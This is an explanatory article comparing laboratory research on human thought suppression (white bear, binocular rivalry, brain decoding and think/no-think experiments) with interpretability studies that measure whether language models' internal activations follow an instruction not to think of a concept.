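# Testing whether humans and AI systems can suppress or redirect their own thoughts

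## What controlling a thought means and what tests measure

Thought suppression is deliberately trying to keep a particular thought out of mind, or to get rid of it once it appears. People try to suppress worries, cravings and memories of former partners. Psychologists have studied thought suppression in the laboratory since 1987, when Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked volunteers not to think of a white bear. Since 2025, researchers have given a similar instruction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, while recording the numbers the models compute internally.

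A volunteer who reports no unwanted thoughts has not necessarily suppressed any. Suppose she agrees not to think of a bear for five minutes and to ring a bell if one comes to mind, and she never rings. She may have blocked the thought, but she may also have spent the time planning dinner and had nothing to block, thought of a bear without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* (Mamat, Levy and Bayley, 2024) points out that a volunteer could satisfy the original white bear instruction by blanking her mind, thinking of a pink elephant, running through a tune or daydreaming. The experimenters also did not check whether anyone was making a continuous effort to suppress anything. To learn more than whether a volunteer reported the thought, researchers need a better test and a clearer idea of what they are testing for.

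### Priming, compliance, regulation and veto

Priming is the automatic activation of a concept because somebody mentioned or implied it. *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language* gives the example that people respond faster to the word "cat" after "dog" than after "table". The usual explanation is that activation spreads between related concepts in memory. Similarly, someone who overhears the word "lemon" briefly thinks of a lemon without deciding to.

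Compliance is a change in thought that follows an instruction, whatever mechanism produces it. Most people will picture their own front door if asked to. If you ask a friend to stop thinking about her ex, and she picks up a thriller and forgets him for an hour, she has complied, even though she may never have stopped a single thought of him.

Regulation means noticing a lapse and correcting it. For example, a man reading a contract regulates his attention when he realises he has been replaying an argument and goes back to the clause where he drifted off. It would not count if he noticed but couldn't return to the contract, or if he drifted back without noticing that he had left it. Bachfischer and Harris (2025), in *Controlling unwanted memories*, mention a looser usage from biology, in which "control" is the ability to direct a process and "regulation" is the mechanism that achieves it.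 The narrower sense is more useful here because one can test whether a system detects its own lapses.

A mental veto is a thinker's decision that stops a thought already under way. The idea is modelled on stopping a bodily action. In *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Inhibitory Control of Thought*, Anderson, Crespo-Garcia and Subbulakshmi (2024) recount how Anderson once knocked a potted plant off a windowsill, quickly reached out to catch it, realised it was a cactus and stopped centimetres short. The mental counterpart would be a driver who sees a car like the one she crashed, feels the memory of the accident starting, and stops it. Philosophers disagree about what such a decision could consist of.

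The four can overlap. Someone who vetoes a thought because an experimenter asked her to has also complied, so evidence of compliance is consistent with a veto but falls far short of showing one. Showing compliance only requires that thoughts vary with the instruction. Showing regulation requires some sign that the system detected a lapse, followed by a correction. Showing a veto would require evidence that the thought had begun, that it ended sooner than it otherwise would have, and that the thinker's decision ended it, rather than another thought happening to displace it.

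### Suppression, redirection and timing

Thought suppression is a goal that people reach in different ways. One is redirection, which psychologists call thought substitution. It means deliberately thinking of something else, such as an urgent errand instead of an ex-partner. Another is direct suppression, which means stopping the thought without replacing it. Nardo and Anderson (2024), in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, note that both lead to similar amounts of later forgetting but involve sharply different brain activity. Direct suppression lowers activity in the hippocampus, a structure that memory retrieval depends on. Redirection leaves that activity level or raises it, as one might expect, since the person is retrieving a different memory.

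Experimenters therefore cannot tell from later forgetting which route a person took, so careful ones check. In *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, Benoit and Anderson (2012) had one group use substitutes and another suppress directly. Afterwards they asked both groups what they had done and tested everyone's memory for the substitutes. The substitution group recalled nearly all of them and the direct suppression group far fewer, which fits the idea that only the substitution group had been practising them.

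Preventing a thought is different from rejecting it after it has arisen, and only a thought that has begun can be vetoed. Fradkin and Eldar (2022), in *If you don't let it in*, used response times to separate the two. Eighty people, in two groups of forty, saw 60 cue words five times each in random order and typed an association every time. One group earned no bonus on trials where they repeated an earlier answer. Suppose someone in that group has already answered "chair" to "table" and now needs another word, such as "desk". She should be slower to answer "desk" if "chair" comes to mind first and she has to reject it, and faster if she has shut "chair" out in advance, because "desk" then has less competition. New answers also tend to be weaker associations, which are slow for everybody, so her group's response times have to be compared with those of the group that was free to repeat.

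People mostly rejected the unwanted word after it had come to mind. A computational model of the response times also showed some prevention. People could reduce the extra strength that an association gains from recent use, and they could avoid returning immediately to the word they had just rejected. Rejecting "chair" is fairly close to a veto, but the word has already fully come to mind, and the person then searches for a replacement.

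### Why "do not think of X" is an odd instruction

An instruction not to think of a bear, unlike one not to touch a stove, is hard to follow without partly breaking it. A person has to remember what she is avoiding, and she has to compare her thoughts with it to know whether she is succeeding. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, describes Anderson and Huddleston's proposal, the goal-integration theory, that naming the forbidden item makes suppression inherently difficult for this reason. Wegner's ironic process theory attributes the difficulty to the checking. Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by never naming the target. They teach people pairs of words, show one word of a pair, and ask them to keep its partner from coming to mind.

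Suppression is difficult but not impossible. Niczyporuk observes that volunteers in white bear experiments usually report fewer thoughts of a bear while suppressing them than a comparison group does, even though the instruction names the animal. Apparently people can retain the instruction in some form without thinking of the bear, at least much of the time.

### What counts as a thought in a language model

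A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it maintains a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each read it and add to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how the numbers encode little more than the current token at the first layer and yield a score for every possible next token by the last. The numbers at any layer are called the model's activations.

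A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and researchers have found that particular directions in this space stand for particular concepts. If *h* is the activation at some position and *v* is a vector of length one pointing in the "aquarium" direction, the dot product *h* · *v* measures how strongly the model represents aquariums there. Researchers call *v* a concept vector and derive it from activations recorded while the model processes text about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which instead finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary by calculating which activations make the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that token now or later. Its output is a ranked list of words. The J-space is the small part of the activations that a few such words can account for.

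The instruction "do not think of X" itself mentions X, and a language model can keep drawing on that word because computation at later positions can use what the model computed at earlier ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, contrasts this continued access with human working memory, which fades within seconds.

Developers build these models in two stages, starting with a base model that learns only to predict text. Further training turns it into a post-trained model, which answers as an assistant and follows instructions. Comparing the two helps identify where an effect came from, since an effect already present in the base model cannot have come from the assistant training.

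Here, a model's "thought" means a representation we can measure in its activations. This definition leaves open whether the model experiences anything. Lindsey (2026) also sets that question aside in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it.

### What each kind of measurement can miss

Self-report is the most direct measure, but it depends on people noticing their own thoughts. In *Unnoticed intrusions* (2013), Baird, Smallwood and colleagues asked students to avoid thinking about a former partner and to press a key whenever they caught themselves doing so. About every 30 seconds, half of the students also saw a question on the screen asking whether they were thinking of the partner at that moment. They answered yes to 18% of these probes while reading and 22% while sitting quietly, even though they were supposed to have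 already reported any such thought. Some of them were probably just slow to notice the thought. Students who got no probes caught about 34 thoughts on average while reading, compared with 16 for those who did, which suggests that a probe sometimes appeared before the student had time to report a thought. Niczyporuk also remarks that when people are told not to think of a white bear, it is unclear whether a passing thought of the instruction itself counts as a thought of the bear.

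A later memory test is less affected by reluctance or wishful reporting. If people recall items they tried to suppress worse than comparable items they didn't, something happened to those memories. But because the test comes afterward, it cannot show whether a given thought arose and was stopped or never arose.

Perceptual tests check whether a thought affects what a person sees. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing a memory reduced its later influence on perceptual identification, which means recognising something that is hard to make out. Other indirect tests time how quickly people recognise a word related to the target. These measures do not rely on introspection, but their results do not consistently agree with how often people report the thought, and Niczyporuk concludes that what they measure remains uncertain.

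Brain recordings can contradict what people report. UNSW's *Can't get you outta my head* (2020) describes an experiment by Roger Koenig-Robert and Joel Pearson in which 15 people read a prompt, either green broccoli or a red apple, and tried for 12 seconds neither to picture it nor to replace it with anything else. Eight were confident they had succeeded, but an algorithm could still tell from activity in their visual cortex which object they were avoiding. Pearson takes this as evidence that people can have mental images without knowing it. That may be right, but reading the word "apple" could also leave a trace that an algorithm can detect, and a scan taken during suppression can't by itself distinguish that trace from an image the person failed to suppress.

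Activations in a language model are far easier to record than activity in a brain, since every number is available, but the methods for interpreting them have limits. The J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, cautions that the J-space is at best an approximation to the space in which the model does its thinking. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours content that stays consistent across token positions. It is therefore well suited to detecting a concept that the model holds throughout a sentence, but probably less suited to detecting a quickly vetoed thought, which would appear at one token and be gone by the next.

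### Baselines and bare mentions

Each of these measurements needs two comparisons. The first is a baseline, which measures how often or how strongly the thought occurs when there is no instruction about it. The second is a condition that names the concept but asks for nothing, because an instruction about a concept also mentions it, and the mention alone may prime the thought.

Suppose a concept appears in 2 of 100 trials when the prompt doesn't name it, 60 when the prompt names it in passing, and 58 when the prompt forbids it. Comparing 58 with the baseline of 2 suggests that the prohibition backfired badly, but comparing it with 60 shows that forbidding the concept had almost the same effect as mentioning it. If the concept appeared in 30 trials when forbidden, the baseline comparison would still suggest backfiring, even though the rate was half that of a passing mention.

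This happened on two of the three tasks Gurnee and colleagues used. Merely mentioning the target word put it into the J-space on most trials, and the word appeared there about as often when the model was told not to think of it. In white bear experiments with people, the comparison group works somewhat like a mention condition, because its members also hear about the bear and have to signal when it comes to mind. Experiments on later memory use baseline items, pairs that people learned but were not reminded of in the meantime, to show how much they would have forgotten anyway.

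Another design compares two instructions that both mention the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) studied a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, as it produced a fixed sentence about a photograph. There were three conditions: an instruction to imagine some other object X, an instruction not to think about X, and no added instruction. In a band of layers in the second half of the network, X was more strongly represented under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95–99% of the concepts tested. For an unrelated concept Z, the figure was 35–59%, about what chance would give. Since both instructions name X, priming by the word cannot explain the gap. Determining whether "imagine" strengthened the concept or "do not think" weakened it would again require a comparison with a bare mention of X.

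## The white bear experiments: trying not to think of something

Harvard University's *Thought Suppression*, a page from Wegner's laboratory, traces the white bear to Fyodor Dostoyevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863). *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), describes an experiment based on Dostoyevsky's idea. Each of 34 psychology students sat alone for five minutes at a time, saying whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice period, half the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they said "white bear" or the bear came to mind. They then spent five minutes trying to think of the bear, again ringing the bell each time. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

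### The counts and the rebound

Wegner and colleagues counted one thought of the bear each time a student rang the bell, mentioned the bear, or did both together. Even when the students were trying to suppress the thought, they reported it 6.8 times on average, or more than once a minute. When they were trying to think of the bear, they reported it 19.2 times. The experiment had no group that heard about the bear and was then free to think about anything, so it cannot show whether trying to suppress the thought works better than making no effort.

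More surprisingly, the order of the tasks mattered. Students who had just spent five minutes suppressing thoughts of the bear reported it 22.1 times when they then tried to think of it, compared with 16.4 times for students who began by thinking of it. This difference is the rebound. Students also rang the bell more and more often during the period after suppression, whereas in every other period they rang it less often as the minutes passed, as one would expect if they were getting bored.

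In the recordings, many students found the task puzzling and soon announced a plan such as "Okay, so I'll think of something else." This worked fairly well while they kept talking. The thought of the bear almost always came back when a student had finished a sentence or a train of thought and fallen silent. Many students therefore chose redirection without anyone suggesting it, so the white bear task probably measures redirection more than direct suppression.

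Wegner and colleagues thought this kind of redirection could explain the rebound. A student trying not to think of the bear might look at the light switch, lose interest, ask herself what she is supposed to be doing, and remember the bear. She then moves on to the door, or to her plans for the weekend. Each time, she forms a weak association between the bear and whatever she used as a distraction. When she is later free to think of the bear, the room is full of reminders. Wegner and colleagues called this negative cueing.

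### One distractor instead of many

If negative cueing causes the rebound, a student who uses only one distractor should form fewer associations and rebound less. Wegner and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 49 students whose recordings were clear enough to use. Two groups repeated the first experiment. A third group suppressed the bear before thinking of it, but was told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, a method the researchers called focused distraction.

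The rebound appeared again. When trying to think of the bear, students who had first suppressed it in the ordinary way reported it 34.1 times, compared with 15.5 times for students who had not yet suppressed it. The Volkswagen group reported it 21.0 times, significantly fewer than the ordinary suppression group. But while trying to avoid the bear, the Volkswagen group thought of it about as often as the others did.

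This fits negative cueing, but two details fit less well. Students who mentioned the Volkswagen more often did not rebound less, although the theory predicts they should. Also, while both groups were suppressing, the ordinary suppression group already reported thinking of the bear more often than the group that had begun by thinking of it. Wegner and colleagues acknowledged that the ordinary suppression group might have been more willing to report thoughts, but replied that it did not spend longer talking about the bear while suppressing. However, the rebound itself narrowly missed statistical significance when they measured it by talking time.

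The talking times also bear on whether students stopped thoughts that had already begun. During suppression, students talked about the bear for 1.4 seconds per reported thought. When they were trying to think of it, they talked for between three and just over four seconds per thought, depending on the group. Cutting thoughts short could produce this difference, but so could ringing the bell without speaking, because a silent ring counts as a thought and adds no talking time. In the first experiment, most of the thoughts reported during suppression were silent rings. Thoughts would also naturally run longer when students were trying to dwell on the bear. Wegner and colleagues cite earlier work by Logan in which people could stop an action midway, but their thoughts seemed to run to completion as long as whatever had triggered them was still present.

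### Ironic process theory

In 1994 Wegner proposed a more general account, the theory of ironic processes, which Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) describe in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*. Suppose a student waiting for her exam results decides not to think about them. According to the theory, this starts two processes. One is a conscious, effortful search for something else to think about, such as what to cook for dinner. The other is a monitor that automatically and unconsciously checks for thoughts about the results, which takes very little effort. In Baird and colleagues' summary, the monitor detects the unwanted thought first, and the effortful part of suppression follows.

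This is a theory of regulation because it involves detecting and correcting lapses, although part of the detecting happens outside awareness. The irony comes from the monitor, which has to stay ready to recognise thoughts about the exam in order to detect them. Wegner argued that this readiness makes those thoughts easier to bring to mind. It usually does little harm, because the search keeps the student's mind on dinner.

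Suppose she also has to remember a long number. Remembering it uses up mental capacity that the search needs, so she finds fewer distractions. The monitor needs hardly any capacity, so it carries on as before. She is now especially sensitive to thoughts about the exam and has little else to occupy her. The theory predicts that the exam will preoccupy her more than if she had been deliberately concentrating on it. Psychologists call this effect immediate enhancement and the extra demand cognitive load. Stress, time pressure and pain should have the same effect as the number.

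The theory can also explain the rebound. When the student stops trying to suppress the thought of the exam, she stops searching for distractions, but the thought still comes to mind easily. Wang and colleagues prefer the older explanation, negative cueing, and expect a rebound with or without a load.

Wegner and Erber had already reported the predicted reversal in 1992. Without cognitive load, people suppressing a thought were less preoccupied with it than people concentrating on it, but under load they were more preoccupied.

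### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. The usual measure is the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here, a positive *d* means the people who suppressed a thought had more of it than the comparison group.

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street published the first meta-analysis of these experiments in 2001. They found that people suppressing a thought had it less often than people concentrating on it, the reverse of immediate enhancement, but had it more often afterwards. A second meta-analysis in 2012 had the same two results. Wang and colleagues objected that neither had separated experiments with a cognitive load from those without one, although Wegner's theory predicts enhancement only under load. They pooled 31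 studies and analyzed the two kinds separately.

| | Number of comparisons | *d* (95% confidence interval) | *d* after correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no load | 35 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | −0.53 |
| During suppression, with load | 7 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) | 0.52 |
| Rebound afterwards | 41 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | −0.07 |

Small studies tend to be published when they find large effects, which distorts the average. The last column gives an estimate of the average corrected for this bias.

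People without a load clearly had fewer unwanted thoughts while they were suppressing them, and the correction shrinks this effect without removing it. But Wang and colleagues included only experiments whose comparison group was trying to think of the target. They left out comparisons with people who were free to think of anything, because someone without a goal cannot fail ironically. That makes sense as a test of Wegner's theory, but it means that −1.38 is the difference between groups given opposite instructions. It is good evidence that people followed the instructions, but little evidence of whether people who try to suppress a thought have it less than people who hear it mentioned and carry on with their day.

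The finding that suppression backfires under load is uncertain because it rests on only seven comparisons with 355 people. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the experiments that found this effect mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times in the Stroop task. In that task, people name the colour of a printed word, and the word's meaning can slow them down. In their list of individual results, all six comparisons that used an indirect measure during suppression leaned towards backfiring, including one with no load. The two that combined a load with self-report leaned the other way. So the kind of measure may matter at least as much as the load. Perhaps suppression makes a thought easier to trigger without making it come to mind more often. Or perhaps, as Wang and colleagues suggest, people under-report thoughts they have agreed not to have.

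The evidence for a rebound is weaker still. Wang and colleagues calculate that the effect in Wegner's first experiment was 0.57, three times the average in the later literature, and that after correction this average is not significantly different from zero. They warn that the correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, so it doesn't rule out a rebound. Still, Niczyporuk points out that the effect went in the wrong direction in 18% of the cases analysed by Abramowitz and colleagues and 46% of those analysed by Wang and colleagues.

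The 1987 design, which several later studies copied, also has a timing problem. One group tried to think of the bear in its first five minutes and the other in its second, so the groups differed in more than whether they had suppressed the thought. Fatigue should have made the second group report fewer bears, which would hide a rebound, but practice could have made it report more. In a follow-up that Wegner and colleagues describe, students who had no chance to practise thinking aloud reported fewer bears during suppression, possibly because people need to feel comfortable with the procedure before they admit to lapses. The suppression group had five more minutes to get comfortable before it tried to think of the bear.

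Even if the rebound is real, psychologists disagree about its cause. Wegner and colleagues rejected one explanation, reactance, which is the tendency to want whatever is forbidden. An order to think of a bear also restricts people's freedom, so reactance should have made students who began with that order unusually good at avoiding the bear afterwards. Those students instead reported it 7.3 times while suppressing, compared with 6.3 for students who suppressed first. Niczyporuk describes another explanation, Förster and Liberman's motivational inference model. A person who keeps thinking of a bear despite trying not to may conclude that she must want to think about it, and then do so once she is allowed to. On this view, the rebound comes from how she interprets her failures and does not require a monitor.

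### Why memory experiments point the other way

Many psychologists have come to view suppression more favourably because of memory experiments, in which people later recall the items they suppressed less well than comparable items. This effect is called suppression-induced forgetting. Niczyporuk compares these experiments with the white bear experiments. They differ in whether the instructions name the target, and also in procedure. In the white bear task, people avoid one thought for several minutes and signal each time it occurs. In the memory task, they avoid about a dozen items for a few seconds each and take a recall test at the end.

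Results from both methods suggest that people have some success while they are suppressing a thought, and the results differ only on what happens afterwards. In the memory task, the unwanted items come to mind less often as people practise keeping them out. The two tasks also engage some of the same brain regions, and people who have many intrusions in one tend to have many in the other, at least early on. Niczyporuk argues that psychologists should establish whether the rebound exists before trying to explain why the methods give different results. She gives the memory experiments more weight because they replicate more consistently, although Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) caution that recent studies have cast doubt on how robust suppression-induced forgetting is.

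The two results may not conflict. The final recall test measures whether someone can retrieve a particular word when she tries, while the last part of a white bear experiment measures how often she thinks of something the experimenter has just named again. Participants don't forget the white bear in ten minutes, and one could be preoccupied with it and still struggle to recall a word she had kept out of mind a dozen times.

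### Testing for images that people do not report

Joel Pearson's group at the University of New South Wales, which ran the brain-scanning experiment described in the previous section, looked for a measure that does not rely on self-report. They first used a visual illusion called binocular rivalry. If one eye sees a red pattern while the other sees a green one, you usually see one colour at a time instead of a blend. Picturing one pattern beforehand makes you more likely to see that one.

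*Unconscious mental imagery* describes an experiment that shows why researchers take this bias as a sign of imagery. People learned to picture green vertical lines when they saw the letter G and red horizontal lines when they saw the letter R. They pictured the lines for six seconds and then looked at the rival patterns. Trying to picture red lines made people with ordinary imagery more likely to see red. It had no significant effect on people with aphantasia, who cannot voluntarily form mental images, even though they had seen the same letters. *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* adds that the bias grows the longer people imagine the pattern and is specific to the location and orientation of what they imagined. Researchers have also separated the bias from the effects of visual attention.

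In *Measuring Thought-Control Failure*, Kwok, Leys and colleagues (2019) used the illusion to test suppression in five experiments with a total of 67 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Controlling Our Thoughts Is Harder Than It Seems* describes the main experiment, in which ten people each completed more than 100 trials. On each trial they read the name of something red (an apple, a chili or a tomato) or green (broccoli, a cucumber or a lime). For seven seconds they either pictured it or tried not to, pressing a key if it came to mind anyway. Then they looked at a red image with one eye and a green image with the other and said which colour was dominant.

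After trying not to picture a red object, people saw red more often than chance, even when they had not pressed the key to report picturing it. In UNSW's *Don't even think about it* (2019), Pearson interprets this as a sensory trace, probably in the visual cortex, of a thought the person was unaware of.

Pearson says that control experiments make a sensory trace the most likely explanation for people's bias towards seeing red. Reading the word "red" might instead have biased them without any image, since the cue named the colour outright, unlike the letter R. But in another experiment, the bias disappeared when people avoided the object by thinking of something else, such as a white cloud. They still had to know which object to avoid, so knowing it was evidently not enough to produce the bias seven seconds later.

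The white cloud condition does not completely rule out priming, because imagining a cloud might have erased a trace left by reading the words. In the experiment with the letters, a bright light during the imagining period weakened the bias in people with ordinary imagery, so later visual activity can evidently interfere with it. The most informative comparison would be with people who read "red apple" and then let their minds wander for seven seconds. If they showed the same bias as people who tried not to picture the apple, the bias would come from reading the words, and the attempt at suppression would have neither caused nor removed it.

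Pearson concludes from the cloud experiment that redirection is a better strategy than direct suppression, and on this measure it did work better. In Wegner's experiment, thinking of a red Volkswagen reduced the later rebound, but people still thought of the bear just as often while they were trying to suppress it. The results might differ because Wegner's students turned to the Volkswagen only after the bear had come to mind, whereas thinking of a cloud for the whole seven seconds may keep the apple from coming to mind.

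People also differ in how easily they can keep a thought out of mind. Kwok and colleagues found worse control in people with high anxiety or schizotypy, a set of traits that resemble mild psychotic symptoms, and better control in people who were more mindful. Arnold and Bouyer (2024) report in *Don't think of a pink elephant* that people with weak mental imagery were less likely to picture things they were trying not to think about, and that their minds wandered more.

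### Decoding the forbidden object

Pearson's group then looked for traces of suppressed thoughts in brain activity. *Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression* (Koenig-Robert and Pearson, 2020) reports the broccoli and apple experiment described earlier, in which the researchers scanned people who either pictured an object or tried not to. Thoughts change the flow of oxygen in the brain, and the researchers trained an algorithm to recognise the patterns that appeared when people deliberately pictured each object. They then applied it to activity in visual areas on trials where people reported successful suppression. The algorithm could still identify which object people were avoiding.

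Because the algorithm had learned from imagery, this result shows that activity during suppression had something in common with activity during imagining, which is better evidence than a difference between apple trials and broccoli trials. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding non-conscious thought representations during successful thought suppression*, claimed that algorithms trained on either imagery or perception could identify the object from both visual areas and executive areas (regions involved in control). The published abstract mentions only visual areas and algorithms trained on imagery.

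However, an algorithm trained on imagery could still be detecting a trace of the prompt. If people read "red apple" before both picturing one and suppressing one, the algorithm could have learned to recognise the after-effects of reading those words. These brain scans follow blood oxygen, which takes several seconds to rise and fall, so activity from the start of a trial lasts well into a 12-second period. Researchers have the same difficulty with Claude, in which a word can remain detectable after an instruction not to think about it. They could reduce the problem in people by leaving the first few seconds out of the analysis. They could also vary the cue, for example by using a written word before imagining and a sound before suppressing, so that the algorithm could not rely on the same cue in both.

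Even a real mental image of an apple might be caused by the instruction. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses the idea that understanding language can evoke involuntary imagery. If so, a person who reads "red apple" may briefly form an image before she can suppress it. The scan would then detect a thought, as Pearson believes, but one that was triggered by reading and might already be fading.

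Pearson told UNSW that the results help explain why forcefully trying not to think about something "always fails", but that is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. An algorithm can identify an object from a faint trace, so its success does not show that the image was as strong as it would have been without suppression. People's reports of success also seem to have reflected something real. Koenig-Robert and Pearson found that reported success went with activity in executive areas, and reported failure with activity in areas for vision and memory. If suppression had made no difference to the image, it would be surprising for the visual areas to be more involved when people said it had failed.

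## The think/no-think task: stopping a memory from coming to mind

*Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (Anderson and Green, 2001) introduced the think/no-think task, the memory task that the previous section compared with the white bear experiments. People first learn pairs of words. They then see only the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind, so any thought of the second word has to come from memory.

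### How the task works

In the first experiment, 32 students learned 40 word pairs such as "ordeal–roach", practising until they could supply the second word for at least half of them. They then went through 377 trials, each showing a cue such as "ordeal" on a screen. For some cues, students had to say the second word aloud as quickly as possible. For others, they had to keep looking at the cue for four seconds without letting the second word enter their minds at all, and they heard a loud beep if they said it by mistake. Nothing on the screen marked these no-think cues, so students had studied them beforehand. Two thirds of the trials called for an answer, which made answering a habit that students had to override on the no-think trials. In later versions, the cue is typically green when people should think of the second word and red when they should not.

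Students saw each think or no-think cue 1, 8 or 16 times. They did not see the cues of the baseline pairs during this phase. They then had to recall the partner of every cue, including the ones they had been avoiding. They recalled a word better the more often they had thought of it, and worse the more often they had suppressed it. After 16 attempts at suppression, which took about a minute in total, they recalled the word less often than the baseline words. This shortfall is called suppression-induced forgetting.

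A reminder usually strengthens a memory. Students saw up to 16 reminders of the suppressed words and none of the baseline words, so if they had ignored the instruction, they should have recalled the suppressed words better than the baseline words.

### The size of the effect in one experiment

Hellerstedt, Johansson and Anderson (2016), in *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, had 32 Swedish speakers suppress 24 words, eight times each. On the final test, people recalled 95% of the baseline words, 89.7% of the no-think words and 94.5% of the think words. Suppression-induced forgetting is baseline recall minus no-think recall:

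95 − 89.7 = 5.3 percentage points.

To allow for differences in how much people remember generally, Hellerstedt and colleagues also divide this by baseline recall:

(95 − 89.7) / 95 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

The researchers counted only the pairs that each person had learned, about 80%, leaving about 19 suppressed words per person on average. A difference of 5.3 percentage points means that the average person forgot roughly one more of those words than they would have without suppressing them.

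Thinking of a word eight times did not improve recall here, probably because people had already learned the pairs too well to improve much. It did improve recall in Anderson and Green's experiments. When practice helps, comparing no-think words with think words mixes the benefit of practice with the effect of suppression, so researchers compare no-think words with baseline words.

The effect can be larger when the test picks up partial forgetting. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, people who suppressed pictures of scenes could still identify 93% of them, compared with 99% of the baseline scenes, but they recalled 12% fewer details (9.8 on average instead of 11.1). The forgetting may not last. Nardo and Anderson's *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* describes a study in which people suppressed memories from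 their own lives. They showed forgetting immediately afterwards, but a few months later both the forgetting and the benefit of practising the other memories had disappeared.

### Testing the memory with a new cue

A student could fail to recall "roach" even if her memory of the word were intact. Perhaps she avoided it by thinking of exams whenever she saw "ordeal", and exams now come to mind first, which psychologists call interference. Or the link between "ordeal" and "roach" might have weakened. Either way, she would have trouble recalling "roach" from "ordeal", but a different cue should still bring it to mind.

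Anderson and Green therefore tested the students again with new cues, such as "insect r___". The students still recalled fewer suppressed words than baseline words, by about as much as with the original cues. Anderson and Green concluded that suppression had made the words themselves harder to retrieve, an effect they call inhibition.

The two tests do not always give the same result. Murray, Anderson and Kensinger (2015), in *Older Adults Can Suppress Unwanted Memories When Given an Appropriate Strategy*, describe an earlier study in which older adults forgot suppressed words when they saw the original cue but not when they saw a new one. Researchers attributed that forgetting to interference. Niczyporuk adds that the effect is generally less robust with new cues, which is a difficulty for the theory of inhibition because the new-cue test is meant to support it.

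A new cue doesn't completely rule out interference either. A student who sees "insect r___" might still run through the pairs she learned and reach "roach" through "ordeal." A recognition test is less open to this objection, because it shows people the word itself. In *Intentional Suppression Can Lead to a Reduction of Memory Strength* (Waldhauser, Lindgren and Johansson, 2012), 22 people suppressed words 18 times each, then saw those words mixed with new ones and had to say which were old. They did worse on the suppressed words than on the baseline words, which suggests that suppression had weakened their memory of the words themselves.

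### Checking that people obeyed and did not withhold answers

A student who has spent half an hour holding back "roach" might keep doing so during the final test. In their second experiment, Anderson and Green tried to prevent this by telling students to answer every cue, even with a guess, and paying them for correct answers, but the amount students forgot hardly changed.

Students might also have forgotten the words because they guessed that the researchers expected them to. In a third experiment, Anderson and Green misled students about what to expect. They said that trying not to think about something makes people think about it more, as when someone lies awake trying not to think about falling asleep, so students could expect to remember the suppressed words especially well. Students rated their belief in this at 4.2 out of 5, but they still forgot the suppressed words.

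In a fourth experiment, 16 students had to recall the partners of certain cues without saying them aloud. They were no longer told to suppress the thought, and the forgetting disappeared, so holding back speech is not enough to cause it. But these students were practising the words in their heads, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the forgetting comes from stopping a memory or simply from not retrieving it. The baseline pairs help more with that question, because students had no reason to retrieve those words during the task either, yet they forgot fewer of them than of the words they tried to suppress.

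People can also disobey by rehearsing the no-think words in case there is a test. Experimenters try to remove the motive by keeping the test secret. Hellerstedt and colleagues told people they were taking part in a study of attention, and interviewed them twice during practice and once halfway through the task to correct any misunderstandings. Castiglione, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta*, gave people a questionnaire after the first practice round and another at the end, which asked about their attention, strategies and whether they had followed the instructions.

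These checks seem to matter, since people who follow the instructions less closely show less forgetting. But they depend on participants reporting their private thoughts honestly and accurately. They also let researchers attribute any failed experiment to participants not really suppressing the memory, unless the researchers decide in advance whose data they will exclude.

### Two ways to keep a word out

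Anderson and Green did not tell students how to keep "roach" out of mind, but later experimenters often give specific instructions. For direct suppression, they tell people to concentrate on the cue, keep their minds otherwise blank, and force the partner out as quickly as possible if it appears. For substitution, they tell people to think of something else. Benoit and Anderson's 2012 study compared the two methods.

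Only direct suppression lowered activity in the hippocampus, and the two methods also relied on different control areas. According to Nardo and Anderson's summary, direct suppression increased activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top of the brain's outer surface behind the forehead, while substitution increased it in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies lower down. Substitution also makes the forgetting harder to interpret, because someone who has repeatedly answered "ordeal" with "exams" has learned a competing pair. Interference from that pair could make her forget "roach" even if she never stopped herself thinking of it.

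Direct suppression is therefore better evidence that people can stop a memory. But focusing on the cue on the screen, such as "ordeal", is also a form of redirection, though it doesn't require retrieving another memory. The lower hippocampal activity is consistent with people stopping retrieval, but also with their being absorbed in the cue and never beginning to retrieve the memory.

The instructions can determine whether people succeed. Murray and colleagues first told 20 younger and 40 older adults to keep words out of mind in any way they liked, and only the younger adults later forgot them. In a second experiment with direct suppression instructions, older adults forgot roughly as much as younger ones. A person who shows no forgetting may therefore be able to suppress memories but not have found a method that works.
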